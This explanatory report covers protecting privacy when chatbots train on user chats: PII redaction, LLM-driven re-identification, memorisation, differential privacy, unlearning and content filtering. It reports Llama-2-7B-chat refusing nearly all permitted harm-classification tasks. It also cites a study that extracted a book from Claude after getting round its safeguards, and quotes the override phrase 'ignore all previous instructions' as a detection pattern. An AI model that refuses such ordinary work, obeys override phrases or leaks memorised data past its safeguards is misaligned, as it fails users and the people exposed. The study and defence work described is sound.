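OpenAI first trained Privacy Filter to predict the next word, as it would a chatbot, and then converted it into a model that labels text. It labels every token in a single pass, using the words on both sides of the token, whereas a chatbot uses only the words before it. Each of the model's eight layers covers up to 128 tokens in each direction.

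The model has eight categories of personal data: names of private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Within each category, a token can be the beginning, inside or end of a detail, or the whole detail. That gives 8 × 4 = 32 classes, and a 33rd class, called background, covers everything that isn't personal. The model calculates a probability for every class for each token.

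Simply taking the likeliest class for each token can produce nonsense. Suppose the model gives these probabilities for a two-word name (the numbers are invented):

| Token | Begins a name | Ends a name | Is a whole name | Background |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ben | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Morgan | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Choosing the most likely class for each word separately would label "Ben" as "begins a name" and "Morgan" as "background", leaving the name without an end. Privacy Filter instead uses Viterbi decoding, which finds the highest-scoring sequence of labels that make sense together. Treating "Ben Morgan" as one name scores highest, at 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Treating "Ben" as a whole name and "Morgan" as background scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and treating both words as background scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A long text has too many possible sequences to compare one by one, so the algorithm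 moves through it token by token and keeps only the highest-scoring sequence ending in each class.

Operators can trade precision for recall at this stage by adjusting six settings, which raise or lower the score for particular moves, such as starting a detail, continuing one or staying in the background. For example, an operator who wanted fewer false alarms might multiply the score by 0.2 whenever a detail starts. The score for the two-word name would then drop to 0.048, just below the 0.05 for leaving both words alone, so "Ben Morgan" would stay in the text. Adjusting the settings the other way makes the filter catch more details but also remove more harmless words.

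OpenAI's own example shows the result:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Before | Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St. Call him at 123 456 7890. |
| After | private_person lives at private_address. Call him at private_phone. |

In a longer example in OpenAI's announcement, the filter replaces a product's launch date in a work email with the label for private dates. The model card defines a private date as one that identifies a private person, such as a date of birth, so by OpenAI's definition the filter should have left the launch date in.

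### How well Privacy Filter works

OpenAI tested the filter on PII-Masking-300k, a large artificial test set in six European languages, and measured a precision of 0.940 and a recall of 0.980, for an F1 of 0.960. These scores were calculated per token. F1 was 0.926 when a detail counted only if the filter found its exact beginning and end.

OpenAI then corrected the test set's labels, and the token score rose to 0.974. Another OpenAI model reviewed details that the filter had flagged but the test set had not labelled, and classified about 10,000 of them as personal data. Human reviewers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with all of them. OpenAI also tried to review the details that the filter had missed, but the model and the human reviewers agreed only 85% of the time, so it left those labels unchanged. This part of the correction could therefore only raise the filter's score.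 The corrections may well be right, since some labels in such test sets are doubtful, but 0.960 is the safer figure to quote.

Recall fell sharply when the text didn't say what a detail was. OpenAI tested short English examples in which a clue such as "my home landline number" came just before the detail, and others with no clue at all:

| Detail | Recall with a clue before it | Recall without a clue |
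|---|---:|---:|
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Name | 0.994 | 0.885 |
| Private web address | 0.942 | 0.835 |
| Account number | 1.000 | 0.797 |
| Secret | 0.708 | 0.361 |
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.318 |
| Date | 0.894 | 0.220 |
| Address | 0.414 | 0.214 |
| All | 0.863 | 0.584 |

Some of these misses are excusable, since a person couldn't be sure what a bare string of digits was either. It is more worrying that the filter missed more than half of the addresses even with a clue. Elsewhere, the model card reports a recall of 0.956 for what appear to be the same 1,181 English examples with a clue first, but doesn't explain the difference.

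Chat users often give personal details without any context. When a chatbot asks for a phone number, for example, the user may type only the digits. Filtering one message at a time loses the clue in the chatbot's question. *CAMP* (2026) points out that Presidio carries nothing over from one message to the next. Privacy Filter can read up to 128,000 tokens at once, enough for most whole conversations, but it makes poor use of distant clues. In one test, users announced that a code word such as "marigold" would stand for their electricity account number, and gave the number much later. The further the number was from the announcement, the less often the filter caught it.

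The filter was weaker in most other languages. With a clue before the personal detail, recall was 0.715 in Turkish, 0.718 in Indonesian and 0.719 in Arabic. In a broader test, Hausa had the lowest F1, at 0.758, while Portuguese reached 0.933. Uppala measured a steeper drop, from 0.397 in English to 0.038 in Persian and 0.027 in Ukrainian. But even the English score was low, and that test counted every person's name in general text, including the names of public figures, which Privacy Filter is supposed to leave alone. Given both sets of results, an operator shouldn't assume the English figures hold in other languages.

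Users also write personal details in unusual ways, sometimes to get around filters. Recall was 0.631 when extra spaces split up a detail and 0.674 when users spelled out the digits as words. It stayed at 0.976 for email addresses written with "at" and "dot", though precision fell to 0.561. When users spelled addresses in the phonetic alphabet, precision was 0.273, partly because the filter flagged "Charlie" and "Oscar" as people's names.

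OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on SPY, an artificial set of medical and legal questions. Before fine-tuning, the filter's F1 was 0.545, with a precision of 0.414 and a recall of 0.795. Fine-tuning on 1% of SPY's training examples raised F1 to 0.879, and using 10% raised it to 0.962. But SPY labels only details about the person asking the question. If the filter also caught a relative's name, that counted as an error, although most companies would want the name removed. Some of the improvement therefore came from learning SPY's own labeling rules. An operator with different rules could benefit in the same way if it first labels some of its own conversations.

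Uppala's outside evaluation of Privacy Filter covered 32 test sets. On most of the sets designed for personal data, the filter's recall was 0.70 to 0.85 and its precision was 0.31 to 0.54, so roughly half or more of its redactions didn't exactly match a labelled detail. It did best on email addresses and phone numbers and worst on names and street addresses. Almost all of these tests, like OpenAI's, used artificial text. OpenAI says it uses a fine-tuned version in its "privacy-preserving workflows", but it has published no scores for that version on real ChatGPT conversations.

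### What the misses add up to

Suppose a company's training conversations contain 100,000 personal details. The filter misses 2,000 of them at a recall of 0.98 and 41,600 at a recall of 0.584. Both recall figures come from the same model, and they differ because of how people phrased things.

For a user, it matters more whether a whole conversation comes out clean. If a chat contains five details and the filter catches each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it catches them all is

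$$0.98^5 \approx 0.90$$

so one such chat in ten keeps at least one detail. For a long history with 50 details, the chance of a clean result is only 36%. With a recall of 0.584, even the five-detail chat comes out clean just 7% of the time.

In practice, a filter's misses are correlated. If it doesn't recognise an unusual surname, it will probably miss that name every time it appears. For the same overall recall, more chats then come out clean, but a few leak the same name repeatedly. This is worse for the people named, because a model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated. OpenAI's model card warns that the filter may miss names from groups that are rare in the training data.

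A second detector helps only to the extent that it catches personal details the first one misses. If two detectors each had a recall of 0.9 and their misses were unrelated, together they would miss 1% of details instead of 10%. The benefit would be much smaller if both often missed the same details, such as Turkish addresses. Details that both miss may reach human reviewers as well as the model.

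### Deleting, labelling or replacing a detail

After finding a detail, the software has to do something with it. Here are three options for an invented sentence:

| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | My sister Ana Reyes lives at 9 Mill Road and needs insulin. |
| Deletion | My sister lives at and needs insulin. |
| Label | My sister private_person lives at private_address and needs insulin. |
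| Realistic substitute | My sister Clara Holt lives at 31 Oak Lane and needs insulin. |

All three leave the mention of insulin in place. Privacy Filter has no category for health, religion or sexuality, so it doesn't solve the Belgian regulator's problem described in the previous section. A company that wants to keep such information out of training needs a separate detector for sensitive topics.

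Deleting personal data leaves the least information behind, but it damages the grammar, and a model trained on many such sentences may learn to write broken ones. Replacing it with labels preserves the sentence structure and lets a reader see that the sentence contained a name and an address. But labels aren't natural language, and a chatbot that sees enough of them in training might start using them in its answers.

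Realistic substitutes keep the text natural. *SurrogateShield* (2026) compared them with labels on 1,123 queries, using BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close two texts are in meaning. Substitutes scored 94.85% and labels 81.59%. A language model asked to guess the original details in 100 messages recovered 1.53% of those replaced by labels and none of those replaced by substitutes. Substitutes also camouflage details the filter misses, because a real name that would stand out among hundreds of labels can't be told apart from hundreds of invented names.

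Replacing personal details can severely damage training. In *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026), researchers replaced personal details in documents by different methods, trained a model on each version to find such details, and tested it on new documents. When labels replaced the details, the model's F1 was 0.000, because it had never seen a real-looking name. With randomly generated fake details, it scored 0.506. Substitutes written by a small language model looked more natural but gave only 0.346, because the language model kept producing similar ones. The comparison between the two kinds of substitute used only 160 training documents. This task was close to the worst case for labels, since the model had to recognise the details they had replaced, and a chatbot learning to explain tax forms would lose much less.

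Substitutes can also teach a model things that aren't true. In the complaint about the Mill Road clinic, the street name identifies which clinic closes at four on Fridays. If the software swaps in "Oak Lane", the model may learn false opening hours for a different clinic. The software also has to use the same substitute each time a conversation mentions the same person, or one sister will look like several people. This requires a list that matches real details to false ones, which is sensitive until the company destroys it.

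The company could avoid all this by discarding every conversation in which it finds personal data. But judging by the donated histories, it would lose about a third of its conversations, including more than half of those about health, job searches and emails. The updated model would then learn least about some of the subjects people most want help with.

### Identifying people from redacted text

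A filter that replaces addresses with a placeholder might turn a user's message into "I'm the only children's dentist in private_address, and I used to row for Norway." A curious reader could still work out who wrote it, because very few people fit all the clues, even if many fit each one. In 2000, the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney estimated that a ZIP code, gender and date of birth together single out about 87% of Americans.

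Until recently, identifying an anonymous writer from ordinary prose took hours of skilled work, which protected most people. Language models have made it cheap. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model with web access on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their real names. With the links, usernames and other direct identifiers removed, the model correctly identified 67% of the users. When it named someone, it was right 90% of the time, and each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

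The same team tried to identify people in interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The model appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm those matches. Lermen and colleagues also warn that the Hacker News users were easier to identify than most, since people who link an account to their real name aren't trying to hide.

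Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, measured how much redaction helps. They created 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people, so that they knew the right answers, and removed all personal names. They then took 143 interviews that at least one model had managed to identify, treated them in several ways, and tested 12 model set-ups on each version:

| Treatment | Average share of people identified |
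|---|---:|
| Names removed only | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks other named entities too | 62.0% |
| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| A trained model removes identifying passages | 35.1% |
| False details replace true ones | 34.2% |

After Presidio's masking, at least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. The tool had changed only 0.42% of the characters, because the clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job described alongside a project and a number of years. False details worked better, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. Blocking web access wouldn't be a complete defence either, because three models identified between 15% and 28% of the full set without searching, using what they had learned in training.

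These rates are far too high to apply to a typical chat, because a model had already identified the people in the 143 interviews, all of whom had a public presence online. When Wen and Li examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up under repeated checks. That rate is probably a better guide to the risk for ordinary people, though interviews about work differ from chats about illness or marriage, and a user's full history offers many more clues than a single interview.

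A model can also infer personal details about people without identifying them. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which ChatGPT users had stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then had a language model infer those facts from the remaining messages. It scored an F1 of 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender, but only 0.51 for age group. Country was easy to infer for Brazilians because they wrote in Portuguese. For gender, the model relied partly on stereotypes, treating technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and it misclassified nearly half of the women as men. It put no user aged 45 or over in the right age group. Inferences like these can harm people whether or not they are correct.

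Rewriting a text more thoroughly makes people harder to identify, but it removes some of what made the text useful. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, developed a rewriting method that kept 6.4 percentage points more of the useful content than an earlier method that gave similar protection. The trade-off remains, because the details that make a conversation informative often also make it recognisable.

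For these reasons OpenAI says that Privacy Filter "is not an anonymization tool". Redacted chats may still count as personal data under the GDPR. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) found that replacing direct identifiers in medical records did not stop a model from memorising indirect ones. Guarding against this requires limits on the training itself, such as differential privacy.

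## Limiting and undoing what a trained model retains

Some personal details will get past any redaction filter and into the training data. Most of them cannot be recovered from the trained model, but models reproduce some training text word for word, especially text that appears many times or late in training.

### Memorisation and extraction

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) distinguishes between memorisation and extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a piece of training text if its weights hold that text in some form. Extraction means getting the model to produce the text. A model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract, so extraction tests give only a lower limit on memorisation.

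The standard test for memorization takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it reproduces the other 50 (about 37 words) exactly. Shorter matches prove little, since a good model can often guess the end of a common phrase. A match also proves nothing if the prompt contained the matching text, as it did when users told Tay to repeat after them.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much apparent memorisation is guessing. The researchers tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries written after training ended. When the model had to produce only 10 tokens, it completed 7.54% of the training passages. It also completed 1.84% of the newer passages, so guessing could account for about a quarter of the matches.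 When it had to produce 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

Models memorise some texts much more extensively. The same team estimated that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, although 100,000 attempts per passage would reliably extract only 12.3% of the book word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial chatbots reproduce books too. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly verbatim when the researchers asked it only to continue the text. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8%, but only after they got around its safeguards, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after 4.0%. Most of their experiments on other books recovered 10% or less.

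These figures are weak evidence of how much of a private chat a model would repeat, because a bestseller, unlike most private chats, exists in many copies online. But they do show that a company can't rely on training its chatbot to refuse such requests.

### Repetition and timing

*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) reported that when a text appeared 10 times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a text that appeared once. Other early extraction studies, reviewed in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), found that larger models memorise more and that longer prompts extract more memorised text.

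Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested the effect of repetition on memorisation. They trained matching models with and without a set of extra texts, including biographies and chats, and repeated each text up to 256 times. After 16 repetitions, an attacker who knew the rest of a biography could use their 8-billion-parameter model to identify a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply when the attacker knew only the name. For chats repeated 64 times, the model could match a description of a user to the right one of ten usernames 34% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Memorisation was weaker when the same texts made up a smaller share of a larger training set.

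When the extra texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them, but when they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorised more than when they were spread throughout. This suggests that user conversations may be especially prone to memorisation, because they usually enter late, in post-training. *Hubble* tested only pre-training, but *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) shows that models can reproduce post-training data too.

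Later updates can also expose details that a model has already memorised. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026), researchers rewarded Qwen3-8B for correct answers to harmless factual questions and could then extract more personal data from it. A company that tests a model for leaks therefore has to repeat the test after each update.

### Removing duplicates

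The cheapest protection is to delete repeated text before training. Kandpal and colleagues found that this made models considerably more secure against extraction.

Most deduplication software looks for exact matches, but near copies also cause memorisation. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, planted 100-token sequences and altered copies of them in the training data of four small models. A copy with 10 tokens replaced contributed at least 60% as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced contributed 13% to 19% as much.

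Chats contain many near copies. Someone looking for work might paste the same CV into 30 conversations, changing a few lines each time. If each version differed by a tenth, the model would retain the CV roughly as well as if it had trained on 18 exact copies, and software that deletes only exact copies of whole documents would miss all 30. Looser matching would catch more, but it would also remove similar questions from different people, which a company may want to keep.

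### Differential privacy

Deduplication makes a model less likely to memorise its training data, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular text won't be memorised. Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much the result of training can depend on any one record.

Suppose two training sets, $D$ and $D'$, are identical except that $D$ includes the clinic message about missed insulin. Training involves chance, so each set could produce many different models. A training method $\mathcal{A}$ is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

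$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Let $S$ be all the models that would reveal that this user takes insulin. Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) limits how much training on the message can raise the probability of producing a model in $S$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the probability can rise by about 10%, at $\varepsilon=2$ it can become 7.4 times as high, and at $\varepsilon=8$ almost 3,000 times as high. Delta ($\delta$) is a small extra probability allowed on top of that limit. Engineers set it well below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of people in the data, because a method with $\delta=1/n$ could publish one person's records at random and still meet the definition.

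The usual training method is called DP-SGD. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*:

1. Pick a random batch of records. For each one, compute the gradient $g$, a list of the small changes to the weights that would make the model fit that record better.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length $C$ by dividing it by $\max(1, \lVert g\rVert/C)$. If $C$ is 1, a gradient of length 8 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
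3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add random noise to the sum, in proportion to $C$. Divide by the batch size and adjust the weights.
5. Keep account of the privacy spent. Every step uses the data again, so the losses accumulate, and engineers choose the noise so that the total stays within the planned $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

If thousands of records support the same pattern, their gradients point the same way and together outweigh the noise. A detail from a single record is mostly lost in the noise. This protects the information about the user's insulin, but it also means the model can't reliably learn the clinic's Friday closing time from one person's correction.

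### Protecting a record or a person

The differential privacy guarantee covers one record, which may be a single message or a fixed length of text, but most users contribute many records. Under pure differential privacy, where $\delta$ is zero, the bound for a user with $k$ records is $k\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=2$ per record and 50 records, the bound is 100, which allows the user's data to raise the probability of a leak by a factor of up to $e^{100}$, or about $2.7\times10^{43}$. A leak with a one-in-a-trillion chance could become almost certain without breaking the bound. The model might still not reveal the user's secrets, but the bound is too weak to guarantee that.

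User-level differential privacy protects all of a person's data as one unit. In one version, the software samples random users instead of random records, averages each user's gradients, and clips that average, so a person with 5,000 messages has no more influence than a person with two.

The protection makes the model worse at predicting text. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on emails from the energy company Enron, using up to ten per sender. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. Perplexity was 19.5 without the protection, 28.5 with a user-level $\varepsilon$ of 8, and 35.2 with an $\varepsilon$ of 1.

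In *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, Google researchers Ganesh and Charles (2025) proved that sampling individual records needed far less noise than earlier calculations had suggested. They also fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on two public datasets, and it performed better than it had without fine-tuning. Sampling whole users usually worked best.

Both versions cap how many records each user contributes. For record sampling, Ganesh and Charles recommend setting the cap at the median number of records per user. In the Enron data, the median was 2 emails per user and the average was 13.2, so a cap of 2 would discard about 85% of the emails. Chatbots probably have a similar split between a few heavy users and many light ones.

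### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025. It has a billion parameters and was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. The VaultGemma Team (2025), in *VaultGemma*, compared it with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with GPT-2 from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
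| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

The VaultGemma team concluded that private training produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma used an older design and training recipe than Gemma 3, so privacy may not account for the whole performance gap between them.

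VaultGemma's guarantee is $\varepsilon\le2$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 760 words. The guarantee counts repeated sequences separately, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times. By the simple multiplication above, seven copies would raise $\varepsilon$ to 14 and allow a leak to become more than a million times as likely, so private training still needs deduplication.

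The team tested about a million training samples and found no memorisation, even when it counted matches that differed by up to 10%. It had found some memorisation in every ordinary Gemma model. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test probably missed the sequences most likely to be memorised.

A chatbot company could apply differential privacy more easily if it did so only when fine-tuning on conversations, rather than throughout training. That would protect the chats, but not personal data the model had already memorised in pre-training.

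### Synthetic conversations

Another option is to train the chatbot on invented conversations instead of real chats. The company fine-tunes a separate model on the real chats with differential privacy, then uses that model to write the invented ones. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that further processing can't weaken the privacy guarantee unless it uses the original data again, so the guarantee also covers the chatbot. Engineers can read and reuse the invented chats without further privacy loss.

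*Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early experiment in which private training worked well. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models on Yelp reviews, then used them to write new reviews for training classifiers. With the GPT2-Large model, private training changed the classifiers' accuracy by only 0.008%. Without it, the model reproduced planted test phrases 80% of the time. But classifying reviews depends on wording that many reviewers share, the kind of pattern private training preserves.

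Facts are harder to learn under differential privacy. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model from 2021, on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. On AI topics too recent for its original training, an automatic checker judged 37.7% of the model's claims correct without differential privacy and 31.6% at $\varepsilon=8$. Besides omitting facts they had failed to learn, the private models made up false ones, partly because the noise added in training spreads probability over more of the possible next words.

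An invented conversation might therefore give the wrong closing time for the Mill Road clinic. A company could reduce this risk by keeping only the invented users' questions and getting the answers from a more reliable source.

Using synthetic data doesn't by itself guarantee privacy, because an ordinary model's paraphrase of a real chat may keep the user's whole story. OpenAI (2025) says it increasingly trains on synthetic data, partly for privacy, but its description doesn't mention differential privacy.

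### Withdrawing data after training

Opting out doesn't change models that a company has already trained. People can ask OpenAI to remove verifiable personal data from its models' outputs, but OpenAI reviews these requests case by case and doesn't promise to remove the data from a trained model's weights. Blocking an answer hides the information from ordinary users, but someone who gets around the block may still be able to extract it.

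Full retraining gives the strongest guarantee that a model retains nothing from a user's data. The company deletes the data and retrains from a version of the model that predates it. It must also delete anything derived from the data, such as synthetic chats, or the new model may learn the same information from them. Retraining for every deletion request would be far too expensive, so in practice a company would collect requests until it trains its next model and keep the old one in service until then.

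A company can reduce later retraining by dividing users into, say, 20 groups, training a separate component on each group's chats, and combining the components' answers. If one user withdraws, the company retrains only that user's component, which removes the user's chats as completely as full retraining would. This advantage shrinks quickly as more users withdraw at once, since 20 withdrawals will on average affect about 13 of the 20 components. Each component also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which may make its answers worse.

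Approximate unlearning takes even less computation. Engineers adjust the trained model so that it is less likely to produce the unwanted text, while trying to preserve everything else. But *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of these methods, lists guaranteeing that a model has forgotten something as an unsolved problem.

Wei and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on the texts they had repeated 256 times, trying to erase half and keep the rest. None succeeded, and each method that weakened the model's memory of the unwanted texts also damaged its memory of those it was meant to keep. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) likewise found that unlearning substantially damaged related knowledge and that standard tests had missed the damage.

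The unwanted information may also survive inside the model. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) could still recover information about supposedly forgotten data from models' internal activity. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found that unlearned models whose outputs looked right still differed internally from models retrained without the data, and that attackers could exploit this by training the unlearned models further. Harmless further training can also restore erased material, which matters for chatbots because companies keep updating them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) investigates this problem.

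User-level differential privacy leaves little to undo if $\varepsilon$ is small, because the trained model is already close to one that the company might have produced without a given user's data. But the company has to decide to use it before training.

### Orders to delete models

Regulators can order a company to delete the model itself, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The US Federal Trade Commission first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had harvested data from Facebook users. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the order covered any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from the illegally collected data.

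Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* reports that the Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement in January 2021 with Everalbum, a photo app maker that had kept photos and videos from people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had 90 days to delete every model or algorithm it had developed even partly from illegally collected user data. The order did not require anyone to prove that a model had memorised a particular photo.

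Neither case involved a general-purpose chatbot. Deleting one would remove the unlawful data's influence completely, but would also take the service away from everyone else who uses it. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how other enforcers and litigants around the world have since begun to invoke the remedy. The commission itself may be losing interest in it. In 2026 one of its members, Mark Meador, described deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. He said all options remained open, but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem".

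## Screening out harmful content

Even a model trained with differential privacy can learn from abuse if thousands of users send the same kind of abuse. Companies use content filters to keep abuse, sexual material, violence and dangerous advice out of the training data. They have to filter every new batch of conversations because users can supply new abuse after launch, as Tay's users did.

### How much harmful content chats contain

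In two large public collections of real chats, filters flagged about 5% and about a third of the conversations.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations that people had with 25 models on a free website between April and August 2023. Visitors didn't have to register, and they agreed to the release by accepting the terms of use. The researchers tried to remove conversations containing personal data but kept unsafe ones for safety research. They ran every message through OpenAI's moderation API, a classifier that scores text for several kinds of harm, and counted a conversation as unsafe if the classifier flagged any message in it. They found 54,427 unsafe conversations, including 33,968 with sexual content, 21,167 with harassment and 863 about self-harm.

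WildChat has grown since researchers measured the personal data in it. *WildChat 4.8M Full* reports that the complete version contains 4,743,336 conversations, after its makers removed about 61,000 that a filter had flagged for sexual content involving minors. They also publish a non-toxic version, which leaves out conversations flagged by OpenAI's moderation API or a second classifier, Detoxify. That version contains 3,199,860 conversations, according to *WildChat 4.8M bucket*, about a third fewer than the complete one. The share left out ranges from 5% of chats with OpenAI's o1-mini to 39% of those with GPT-4o.

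Neither collection is typical of commercial traffic, so a company has to measure its own. Ai2, the research institute behind WildChat, warns that its service mainly attracted developers and other people in IT, and that anonymity may have encouraged toxic conversations. The LMSYS website invited people to compare models, and many tried to provoke the models. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) found that the share of the website's English conversations in which users sent harassing messages ranged from 0.54% for one model to 7.21% for another. The models differed most in the first messages they received, before they had replied, so most of the gap came from who used them.

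### Word lists, classifiers and written policies

The simplest filter is a list of words and phrases. Zeng and colleagues compiled one to detect mistreatment of chatbots, with 7 to 16 patterns in each of eight categories. It worked well where the wording was distinctive: 82% of its matches for phrases like "ignore all previous instructions" were real attempts to override a model's rules. But only 12% of its matches for profanity and 1% of those for hate were real mistreatment. People also swear in stories, quote abuse, and paste it in for a chatbot to translate or classify.

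A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, then scores each new message for each kind of harm. It can detect a threat that contains none of the words on a blocklist.

Zeng and colleagues ran their word list and OpenAI's classifier over the same 1.5 million user messages. The classifier flagged only 10% of the word list's matches as harassment or hate, and the word list matched 20% of the messages that the classifier had flagged that way. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.12. Much of the disagreement arose because the word list is meant to catch attacks on the chatbot, including ones with no toxic language, such as "Ignore all previous instructions." The classifier is meant to catch toxic content, which can include a polite request for a racist joke. The researchers also found four cases of mistreatment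 among 29 messages that neither filter had flagged, though that sample is too small to give a reliable rate.

A general-purpose language model can instead apply a written policy. The operator describes what counts as harmful, lists the exceptions, and asks the model to judge each message. The operator can change the rules by editing the policy, without labelling new examples or retraining the model. Zeng and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 Max this way to check their word list. Their instructions covered only hostility that users directed at the assistant in their own voice, and exempted quotations, fiction, code and translation requests. One of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the model's verdicts, and these labels matched the model's on 91% of the profanity cases.

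In an early test of this method in 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave several models descriptions of five kinds of harm and asked them to classify 110 difficult messages. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.71, against 0.36 for OpenAI's purpose-built classifier. The test put the classifier at a disadvantage because the researchers had picked toxic messages that its previous version had missed. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.00 because it refused nearly all the tasks, so a model trained to avoid harmful topics may be unable to screen for them. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, improved from 0.35 to 0.65 after the team fine-tuned it on flagged messages with explanations written by GPT-4.

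### Thresholds and base rates

A classifier scores each message, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a message counts as harmful. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones.

Suppose a company screens a million messages, of which 1% are harmful. A filter with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2% removes 9,500 of the 10,000 harmful messages and lets 500 through. It also removes 19,800 of the 990,000 harmless ones, so two of every three messages it removes are harmless. The second row of this table shows what a higher threshold might do (its recall and false positive rate are invented):

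| Filter | Harmful removed | Harmless removed | Harmful let through | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall 95%, false positive rate 2% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 500 | 32% |
| Recall 80%, false positive rate 0.2% | 8,000 | 1,980 | 2,000 | 80% |

A filter's mistakes are concentrated in certain material, such as fiction, quotations and sometimes particular dialects, so the updated model will learn less from that material. If the 19,800 harmless messages that the filter wrongly removes were a random sample, a company with plenty of data could easily spare them. The 500 harmful messages that it misses make up about 0.05% of what remains.

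Requiring two filters to agree reduces false alarms. Zeng and colleagues checked messages that OpenAI's classifier had flagged for harassment or hate. Of those flagged by the classifier alone, 8% were attacks on the chatbot, compared with 35% of those that also matched the researchers' word list. But the filters agreed on only 3,240 messages, so requiring agreement would let through most of the messages that either filter flagged.

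### Judging a message or a whole conversation

A filter that checks each message separately can't distinguish a harmless "How many would it take?" in a chat about floor tiles from an alarming one in a chat about sleeping pills.

LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023), a set of real messages that four researchers labelled for testing filters, covers only the first round of each conversation. Zeng and colleagues found that in the LMSYS chats, attempts to override a model's rules were concentrated in first messages, while insults and threats increased as the conversation continued. A filter could therefore score well on opening messages and still miss much of the abuse that comes later.

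Dropping a whole conversation because of one flagged message multiplies the false alarms. With a false positive rate of 2% per message, and mistakes that are independent of each other, the chance of losing a harmless conversation with ten messages is

$$1-0.98^{10}\approx 0.18$$

Reading the whole conversation and giving it a single verdict avoids this, but it takes more computation and may miss a short harmful passage in a long chat.

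### What to do with a flagged conversation

Suppose the user who complained about the Mill Road clinic had also used a slur for the receptionist, and the chatbot had joined in. The company could drop the conversation, mask parts of it, or replace the chatbot's reply.

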